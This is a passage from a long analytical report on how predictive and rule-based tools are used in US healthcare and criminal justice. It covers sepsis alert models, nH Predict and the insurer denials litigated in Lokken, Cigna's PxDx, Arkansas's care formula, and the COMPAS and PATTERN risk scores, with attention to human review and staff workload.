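A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, supports them. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues assigned emergency patients either to standard care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists also saw a warning from Epic's model. The analysis included 598 patients. Barey said that patients with sepsis in the warning group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. They also spent more days alive and out of hospital, according to Case Western Reserve University. The trial was small and ended early, which tends to exaggerate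 a benefit, but it tested the model as staff would use it. The Michigan researchers had tested the score alone and left out stays in which staff could have received an alert. However, Kamran and colleagues cite research elsewhere that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

So Epic was right that workflows matter, although a workflow that starts with an alert can't help the patients the model misses. But the company also claimed that the technology reduced the burden on staff. Barey said that MetroHealth had improved care "without increasing resources", but she gave no figures for the hours its pharmacists and doctors spent on the warnings. Ochsner (2024), a Louisiana health system that reported good results with Epic's model, had paired it with virtual nursing support.

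### The revised model

The 2021 results are for software that Epic has since revised. The second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and each hospital can tune it using data from its own past patients. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that Epic then stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, according to Epic figures quoted in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

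Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Depending on the site, the new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. Staff would therefore do roughly half as many evaluations to find each case.

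When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. It therefore passed a test that the old version had failed. In cases where the model was ahead of the doctors, its typical lead ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

The table converts the results to 1,000 patient encounters, again assuming one 10-minute evaluation per flagged patient.

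| Site and version | Sepsis cases | Patients flagged | Correctly flagged | Cases missed | Minutes per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version (2018–19) | 66 | 181 | 22 | 44 | 83 |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 189 | 25 | 16 | 77 |
| Oregon Health & Science University, second version | 64 | 148 | 38 | 26 | 38 |
| Emory, second version | 35 | 84 | 21 | 14 | 40 |
| MetroHealth, second version | 18 | 54 | 11 | 7 | 50 |

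The top row is only roughly comparable with the others, because the 2021 study defined sepsis differently and used a threshold that caught fewer cases. In the other four rows, Michigan would have to spend about twice as long as Oregon on each true case, so a buyer cannot work out its staffing needs from another hospital's results.

The table also leaves out some patients. The second version is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%. The researchers' definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis no doctor treated would not count as a case.

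Wong, Currey and colleagues still consider the number of alerts a concern. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each sepsis case that develops within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after each alert, which reduces the total but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. The researchers recommend bedside screening by nurses or team meetings to sort true alerts from false ones, which also takes staff time.

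### TREWS and COMPOSER

Two systems developed at universities have stronger evidence of saving lives. One is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University. At five hospitals it screened 469,419 encounters over two years and raised 31,591 alerts, or 67 per 1,000 encounters, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. It caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At 10 minutes per evaluation, that is about 26 minutes of staff time for each confirmed case.

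The developers achieved this partly by having the version described in that paper raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, as clinicians had requested. Waiting for that sign reduces false alarms but gives less warning. The software also accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or about 19% in relative terms, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Every patient had an alert, so the study compared quick and slow responses rather than care with and without TREWS. The researchers did not assign response times at random. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or when the diagnosis was more obvious, and either could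 explain part of the difference.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, an algorithm developed at the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis up to four hours ahead. COMPOSER labels a case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score when the patient's data look unlike anything in its training data or contain likely errors. This avoids some false alarms, but staff have to judge those patients without a score.

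Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared outcomes before and after two emergency departments introduced the COMPOSER model. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis between January 2021 and April 2023. In-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 17% in relative terms, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. The alerts went to nurses, who passed on about 55% of them to doctors, so nurses did much of the sorting. Other changes over the same period, such as the easing of the pandemic, may have improved survival. Several of the researchers had also developed the model.

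*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and also finds a benefit, with a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. This supports alerts in general, but a hospital cannot use it to choose a product or estimate how many nurses it will need.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses a model to estimate every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within four hours. Clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the procedure for responding to its predictions while others were still developing the model, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

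The alerts go first to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who watch a list of patients on a web page. When a patient appears at high risk, a nurse reads the record, phones the doctor in charge and discusses whether to start treatment. The nurse then checks that the tests and antibiotics follow. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the project, found that nurses also had to work out when to call a busy doctor and how to raise the subject with someone who outranked them.

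During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. If a nurse spent 15 minutes on each of these 21 patients, the work would take more than five hours a day, or slightly more than one full-time job over a year. Someone also has to do it at night and at weekends. Duke could give it to a team already on duty around the clock, but a smaller hospital might have to create new posts.

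*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project also needed significant investment in training and in building trust among staff. The paper describes how Duke introduced the system and planned to evaluate it, but not whether it reduced deaths. Sepsis Watch is therefore good evidence of how much labour a carefully designed alert system requires, but weaker evidence of its benefit to patients.

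### Harm to patients

Nobody has shown that Epic's first model caused deaths. The 1,709 patients it missed at Michigan still had doctors and nurses looking after them, and about 60% received timely antibiotics. The others might have been treated just as late without the model. A missed case does harm only if the model makes staff notice it later than they otherwise would, for example because they take the absence of an alert as reassurance. That is plausible, since automation bias had this effect on breast-screening readers, but the Michigan study could not detect it.

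Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics and take staff away from sicker patients, but they did not measure either effect. Epic (2021) states that the MetroHealth trial found no increase in harmful interventions, such as excessive antibiotics or fluids. But the trial had only 598 patients and could easily have missed a rare harm.

The better-supported criticisms of the first model are that hundreds of hospitals relied on it before independent researchers had tested it properly, and that at Michigan it gave doctors little information they did not already have. The second version is clearly more accurate, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether it reduces deaths.

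## Insurers' denials of care

An insurer that stops paying for a patient's care too early keeps the money unless the patient appeals and wins, whereas a hospital that acts on a false sepsis alert wastes its own nurses' time. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, says a doctor makes every decision to refuse care. Internal documents, court filings and a federal review of denials now make it possible to test part of that claim.

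### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility when a patient leaving hospital needs daily nursing or therapy that is practical only in such a facility. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that the government pays to provide Medicare benefits, often hire a company to check whether each patient still qualifies. One of these companies, naviHealth, works for several of the largest insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020. It uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT explained how the software works in articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

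A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's main diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, then answers questions about daily life, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software looks for similar patients in a database of about six million people who have received this kind of care. It uses their records to estimate the hours of therapy the patient will need, the length of the stay and a discharge date. naviHealth runs the software in the hospital and again when the patient reaches the nursing home.

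The company has not published the formula or any study of its accuracy, but STAT reports that the estimated stay reflects an average. Suppose the ten most similar patients stayed 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 32 days. Their average stay is 16.5 days, which is a sensible estimate for planning. But four of the ten stayed longer than that, and the patient who stayed 32 days would have lost about 15 days of care if payment had stopped on the estimated date.

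The database also records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A naviHealth spokesperson said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members. If insurers cut some of those stays short, the software was trained on the shortened stays.

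These weaknesses matter less if naviHealth uses the estimate only for planning. By day 16, a nurse can look at the patient, so nobody needs a forecast of the patient's condition that day. This gives reviewers a big advantage over someone checking a predicted risk of rearrest.

naviHealth didn't sell insurers a way to cut their own staff. It offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and to share the savings. A 2022 paper by executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought the company, put the savings at more than 20% per episode of care. Former employees told STAT that the number of clinical staff rose significantly after the purchase. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about jobs therefore doesn't fit nH Predict, although their claims about the vendor's defence and the quality of review might.

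Nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, so there was real waste to cut. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding what a patient needed, but objected to how their managers used it.

### One patient's stay

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and, after surgery, entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that estimated a stay of 15 days, until about 18 August. Staff were still moving Millam with a mechanical lift when she and her daughter received notice a couple of days after that date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday, that the insurer had stopped paying.

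Millam appealed to the insurer and lost. She then appealed to Livanta, an outside organisation that reviews such disputes for Medicare, and lost again. Livanta found no medical issues that called for daily skilled nursing. Her family kept her in the nursing home anyway, and she went home in late October owing almost $40,000. A judge heard her case a few days later and ruled on 25 November that the insurer had given no good reason to refuse care for a patient who was still "a safety risk", and that her treatment should be paid for in full.

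The dates suggest that the estimate influenced the denial, but they can't prove it, and UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case. However, Livanta, a reviewer outside the company, had looked at the case and agreed with the denial. Medicare doesn't cover a nursing home just because a patient can't wash or walk alone, so some of these disputes are honest disagreements about whether the patient needs skilled care.

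The record is clearer for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose plan, Security Health Plan, also used naviHealth. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Two days before the plan denied coverage, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure to assert that she no longer qualified. Payment stopped on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge called the plan's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. So in at least one case a doctor made the decision, as the company says, but used the prediction to justify it.

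### The 3% and 1% targets

STAT obtained documents that set performance goals for naviHealth's case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' total nursing-home days within 3% of the total that nH Predict had projected. In 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1%. If the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

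One case manager had 27 patients. If their stays varied as much as the ten in the example above, chance alone would typically make their total length of stay differ from the projection by about 8%. Even if the software's estimates were right on average and every patient stayed exactly as long as needed, the total would exceed the projection by more than 1% for roughly four such groups in ten. The manager could meet the 1% target every time only by cutting some stays short.

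Former employees said they could be disciplined for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her daily caseload.

A training document told case managers that when a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, they should explain that the software had compared the patient with similar people across the country. The document added, "Why would this patient be any different?" There is often a good answer, such as pneumonia caught during the stay, but the wording puts the burden on the nurse to find it.

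Some employees did catch errors. In internal messages from 2021, they complained that medical reviewers had ended payment for patients whom the employees had marked as not ready for discharge, including people who still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. Like Allegheny County's call workers, these employees had the information to disagree with the estimate, but the medical reviewers could overrule them.

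UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards staff for doing so. It said that medical directors base denials on Medicare's criteria and that the tool is a guide for patients, families and nursing homes. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient. The target makes more statistical sense as a company-wide measure, because chance differences mostly cancel out over many thousands of stays. But one of the documents listed it among a single case manager's goals.

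STAT's evidence is strong for journalism because it includes internal documents as well as interviews. But most of the former employees it interviewed were anonymous, and no court has yet ruled on their claims.

### UnitedHealth's account of its reviewers

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the fullest version of the company's defence, drawing on sworn statements by its staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and nursing homes. They can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training. They apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict".

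This design is good in principle. Like Humata's software, the coordinators can only decide in the patient's favour, and every refusal needs a doctor. But a length-of-stay target would undermine the design, because a coordinator who used the power to approve would be more likely to miss the target. STAT's sources also described a less generous system, in which managers questioned extensions and doctors refused most requests for them.

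The company acknowledges that nH Predict helps to set the date when a coordinator reviews whether a patient still qualifies, although the coordinator can choose another date. The estimate therefore has some influence even if no doctor sees it. A patient reviewed on day 15 can lose coverage that day, when a patient not due for review until day 25 would probably still be covered. STAT reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the software projected.

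The medical directors' workload does not look impossible. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays. If each had 27 patients and a typical stay lasted 17 days, about 2,400 stays would end each day. If all of them went to a medical director, each director would have about 27 cases in a working day, or 18 minutes per case. Many stays must end without dispute, which would leave more time for the rest. But the same doctors may also handle requests for admission, and a patient's file can run to hundreds of pages.

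Reviewers who have enough time may still not use it well. In 2021 a supervisor told naviHealth staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company had not known of this complaint and that it trained its reviewers to read every document in a case.

### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care, and that this saved the labour cost of reviewing each case. The plaintiffs still have to prove these claims.

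Gene Lokken, for whom the case is named, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care on 20 July, after less than three weeks, without reviewing his therapist's notes, which described weakness and reduced mobility. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Even if the denial was wrong, UnitedHealth probably would not have owed the whole year, because Medicare's nursing-home benefit normally ends after 100 days.

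A patient who wins an appeal may gain only a few days before having to appeal again. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won her appeal in September 2023, but by then UnitedHealth had already sent her a second denial. She lost the next appeal and paid about $10,000 to stay. Gloria Bent described a similar sequence to STAT. She overturned two denials of her husband's care but not the third, which came a few days after her second win. He went home with a fever and returned to hospital the next day with meningitis.

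In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims, and the remaining question is whether they did.

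This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. To win, the plaintiffs must show that UnitedHealth did not decide claims the way it had promised. The court will not decide whether each patient needed more care, because Medicare has its own appeals process for that.

The two sides have since argued about evidence. In U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

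- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the savings on care after hospital that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- the pay, performance reviews and discipline of coordinators and medical directors
- what the company's internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool.

The documents on pay and discipline could confirm or refute STAT's account of the targets. But Elkins ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code, because they are not relevant to a contract claim. So the trial is unlikely to establish how accurate nH Predict is.

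Elkins also noted a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. She cited this to explain why older documents were relevant, and put off deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage. The rise could come from the software, naviHealth's other practices, or a change in the patients.

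UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. In August it asked to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect refund a price that a regulator approved. It chose this defence because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance, as they explain in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). They objected that UnitedHealth could have raised the defence in 2023. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add it on 1 September.

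As of December 2026, the case is still a long way from a verdict. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. UnitedHealth's response was due in March 2027, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a further scheduling order from 18 September. William Hull, one of the plaintiffs, has died, and his executors have taken his place.

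### The "90% error rate"

The complaint in *Lokken* claims that UnitedHealth knows its model, nH Predict, "has a 90% error rate", the best-known number in the case. The plaintiffs later explain that they believe patients win more than 90% of their appeals, whether through the company's internal process or before a judge, so the figure is a reversal rate among appealed denials. An error rate for nH Predict would have to compare its estimates with how long patients needed to stay, and include all the patients for whom it was roughly right.

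As with Michigan's fraud findings, the appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest, and some denials were reversed because of records the first reviewer hadn't seen. If UnitedHealth's account is true, the appeals overturned decisions made by doctors rather than software, which would be a different problem.

The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. It bases this figure on a study of plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, not of Medicare Advantage plans.

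Much better figures have since come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a review by the inspector general of the US health department. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage companies in June 2024. The companies denied 12% of the requests. Patients or their doctors and hospitals appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

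Out of every 1,000 requests, the companies denied about 120. About 22 of these denials led to an appeal, and the patient won about 21. The other 98 or so went unchallenged. The companies reversed about 17% of all their denials (0.18 × 0.95), and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
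| Half | 58% |
| 95%, the same as the reversal rate on appeal | 95% |

The table counts every reversal as a wrong denial. The top row is too optimistic because it assumes that every patient with a good case appealed, and the bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the opposite reason. A sick person leaving hospital may drop a good case because there is no time to appeal, so the true figure could be far from the top row. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

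naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. Some of the difference in denial rates may reflect different patients, but the reversal rate is hard to defend. A contractor whose decisions nearly always fail on a second look is either making poor decisions or making them before it has the right documents.

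These findings do not show that nH Predict caused the denials. They concern admission to a nursing home, while STAT's reporting and the *Lokken* case mostly concern patients already there. HHS OIG's summary names naviHealth but not its software. UnitedHealth also told the Minnesota court that coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of these admission reviews since May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspector general studied.

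If that is right, the 97% reflects errors by naviHealth's human reviewers working without the tool. The software would not be to blame for those errors, but the company's main defence would be weaker. UnitedHealth asks the public to trust its coverage decisions because physicians make them, and its insurance customers reversed nearly all of those physicians' refusals that were appealed.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

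The most direct measurement of rubber-stamping comes from another insurer, Cigna. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether Cigna pays for the billed procedure given the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signs the refusals. Citing internal documents, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

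At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, about a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Spending six minutes on each case would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 100 doctors working full time. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it, so the doctors must have been approving refusals in batches. If ProPublica's figures are right, the time alone is enough to show rubber-stamping here, unlike in Toronto.

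The figures do not show how many refusals were wrong. PxDx compares codes with a list and forecasts nothing, so it is not predictive AI. In its answer to a lawsuit in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm".

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits that followed were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It has said that it uses PxDx for common, low-cost procedures and runs the check after the procedure, so a denial can leave the patient with a bill but doesn't prevent treatment. This is a reasonable defence of automatic checks, because a doctor has little to decide when a bill lists a test that the plan never covers for that diagnosis.

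It is a weak defence of the doctor's signature, though. The doctor adds nothing if the rule settles the case, and Cigna could then say openly that software refuses the claim. If the case needs medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise it. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and that California law required an individual examination of each claim. Cigna replied that the plaintiffs had described no facts showing an illegal scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

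The California court has also narrowed this case, dismissing every plaintiff's claim under the federal provision that lets members recover unpaid benefits, and other claims by three of them. Two plaintiffs remained when the parties filed *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. The filing also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

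On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million Cigna members, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the dispute, as Hoff (2026) reports in Law360. Under the timetable the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply. The speed of review matters so much at this scale because a person who has received a small bill has little reason to spend hours disputing it, and a company that refuses hundreds of thousands of small claims saves a lot of money if most people pay.

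### Arkansas's home-care formula

UnitedHealth and Cigna at least gave a doctor the power to disagree, but Arkansas removed that power. Its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and eating. A nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of help to give. In 2016 the state replaced the nurse's judgement with a formula. Nurses still visited and asked questions, but software used the answers to sort people into groups, and the group determined the hours.

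Many people lost a large part of their care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her saw her condition but could not change the result.

The state had a fair argument for the formula, because two people with the same needs could receive different hours depending on which nurse visited them. A formula would treat them alike, but it would also repeat any error for everyone the error applied to. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas, who challenged the system in court, discovered that the software had left out problems related to diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error alone produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours.

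A nurse with the power to override might have limited the damage. She could see that a person who couldn't get out of bed had just lost nearly half of her help, without having to understand the formula or judge a forecast. Allegheny's call workers corrected many faulty scores using less obvious evidence. Overrides would also have brought back some of the inconsistency that the state wanted to remove, so Arkansas would have had to record them and look for patterns. Those records could have exposed the coding errors much earlier.

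In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula because the state had introduced it without proper public notice, not because it was inaccurate.

### WISeR's safeguards

Medicare's WISeR pilot began in January 2026, and CMS planned it to run for six years. It brings prior authorization by private contractors to some services in traditional Medicare, where patients have rarely faced it. The pilot pays contractors according to what they save, which gives them an incentive to refuse requests. To counter this, CMS requires a qualified clinician to make every refusal, and a contractor loses its payment for any refusal overturned on appeal.

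The first safeguard resembles the arrangement at naviHealth, where a physician also makes every denial. The inspector general's figures show that this does not ensure good decisions.

The second safeguard goes further because it makes the contractor lose money for a mistake, though the loss may be small. If a contractor earns $100 for each refusal, and patients and doctors get 17% of wrongful refusals overturned, the same share as for all denials in the inspector general's review, then for every 100 wrongful refusals it gives up $1,700 and keeps $8,300. Losing the fee leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request. To make wrongful refusals unprofitable at that reversal rate, CMS would have to take back the fee for each overturned refusal and also charge a penalty of almost five times the fee.

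WISeR could do better than this calculation suggests. Doctors can resubmit a refused request with more evidence, and a surgeon who wants payment for an operation has a stronger motive to challenge a refusal than a patient who is leaving hospital. If doctors got most wrongful refusals overturned, the contractors would have a good reason to avoid making them.

Neither safeguard deals with delay. A request waiting in a queue has not been refused, so a clinician has no refusal to sign and the patient has nothing to appeal. Software can approve easy requests within minutes, but the others have to wait for a clinician, and a contractor that employs too few clinicians will build up a backlog of them. For a patient in pain, a wait of several weeks can do much the same harm as a refusal. CMS could reduce that risk by publishing waiting times for requests that need a clinician separately from those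 for requests that software approves.

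## Risk scores in US courts, prisons and parole

Judges often reject risk scores, but that doesn't show that the scores they reject are the inaccurate ones. Courts should still be one of the better places to find human review that works, because judges usually give reasons in open court and can ignore a score without asking permission. Judges also have no financial interest in the decision, whereas an insurer's doctors work for a company that saves money when they refuse care. In some prison and parole systems, however, the officials who meet the person being scored have little or no power to reject the score.

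### Where a score enters a case

Over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk scores before trial, according to Liu and colleagues. Other scores are used after conviction, in sentencing, prison and parole.

| Decision | Example | What the score can affect | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Public Safety Assessment, New Jersey | Release, conditions such as supervision, or jail until trial | The judge |
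| Sentencing | COMPAS, Wisconsin | Probation or prison | The judge |
| Prison credits | PATTERN, federal prisons | Whether a prisoner can use credits for early release | The warden, if the prisoner petitions |
| Parole | COMPAS, New York | The parole board's view of the risk | The board, which must explain a refusal that departs from the score |
| Parole | TIGER, Louisiana | Whether the board may consider the person at all | The board can refuse someone rated low risk, but cannot consider anyone rated higher |

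The rules also differ on whether a judge must consider the score. New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017 and required judges to consider a score, but left the decision to them. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's survey of other states, Kentucky requires judges to consider a risk assessment at sentencing, while Indiana's highest court only encourages it.

The Public Safety Assessment is one of the simplest tools and has a public formula. Court staff take nine facts from a defendant's record, without an interview. Four of them go into the score for missing a hearing:

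- a charge already pending at the time of the arrest: 1 point
- a previous conviction: 1 point
- a missed hearing in the past two years: 2 points, or 4 for two or more
- an older missed hearing: 1 point.

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. A man with a pending charge, a previous conviction and one recent missed hearing has 4 points, which gives a score of 4. If a clerk enters the missed hearing twice, he has 6 points and a score of 5. His lawyer can find that mistake by re-adding the points, if there is time before the bail hearing, which may last only a few minutes. The lawyer can't do the same with COMPAS, because its weights are secret.

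### Errors that reached prisoners

Glenn Rodríguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when New York's parole board denied him parole in 2016. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score. The prison official who filled in his assessment had wrongly answered "yes" to one question.

Rodríguez found the error himself, but he couldn't calculate how much it had raised his score because the formula was secret. He asked other prisoners with similar backgrounds to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on the question with the error, which convinced him that this answer made a large difference. The vendor could have found out in seconds by changing the answer and running the software again.

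He returned to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score and had to argue for parole in spite of it. This time the board released him. The official who completed the form could have corrected it by checking the prisoner's file, without knowing the formula. The board could also have asked for a new assessment. The formula's secrecy probably made it easier for them to do nothing, since a prisoner who can't show that an error matters is easy to ignore.

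The score may not have been the only reason for the first refusal. New York's commissioners often deny parole for other reasons, even to people with low scores. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) found that the board based its denial at least partly on the original crime in 90% of the interviews they sampled. In 40%, it cited vague concerns about public safety.

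Since 2017, New York's rules have required the parole board to give an individual reason when it refuses parole despite a low risk score, which gives prisoners grounds for appeal. Adolfo Rodriguez, who was serving 25 years to life for murder, argued that the board had failed to consider his COMPAS results or had departed from them. The New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) set aside the refusal. A low score can therefore help a prisoner challenge the board, although Glenn Rodríguez found it very hard to challenge a high score that was wrong.

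The federal prison system made scoring errors on a much larger scale. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners earn 10 or 15 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, and can use up to a year of credit to bring forward their release. PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) rates their risk by adding up points for age, criminal record, breaches of prison rules, completed programmes and other factors. Generally, only prisoners rated minimum or low risk, rather than medium or high, can use their credits. At the faster rate, a prisoner needs about two years of programmes to earn the full year off, so a wrong rating could delay that person's release by a year.

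NPR's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reported that the Justice Department rushed out the first version of the tool to meet a deadline from Congress. The department then had to fix mathematical and human errors, and about 14,000 people still ended up in the wrong risk category.

Prison case managers could not easily catch mistakes of this kind. They handled one file at a time, and a plausible total gave them no reason to suspect the arithmetic. The department could have caught the mistakes before launch by scoring a sample of prisoners by hand and comparing the results, but the deadline left little time for testing. The Act requires the department to review and revalidate the tool every year.

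The warden's power to make exceptions is also not much help to a prisoner whose points were added up wrongly. A warden can let a prisoner with a higher rating use credits after finding that the prisoner would not be a danger, has made a good-faith effort to reduce the risk, and is unlikely to reoffend. A prisoner should not have to prove any of that because of an error in adding up the points.

### The warnings in *Loomis*

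The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had far more freedom than a federal case manager, and he had a substantial reason for the sentence apart from the COMPAS score. He believed Loomis had been involved in the drive-by shooting, although prosecutors had dropped those charges in the plea deal, and he warned Loomis that he would treat them as a serious aggravating factor.

The judge later said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his other findings, but the score was based largely on the criminal record he had already read. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, testified that judges did not know whether the software was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. He thought there was a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was.

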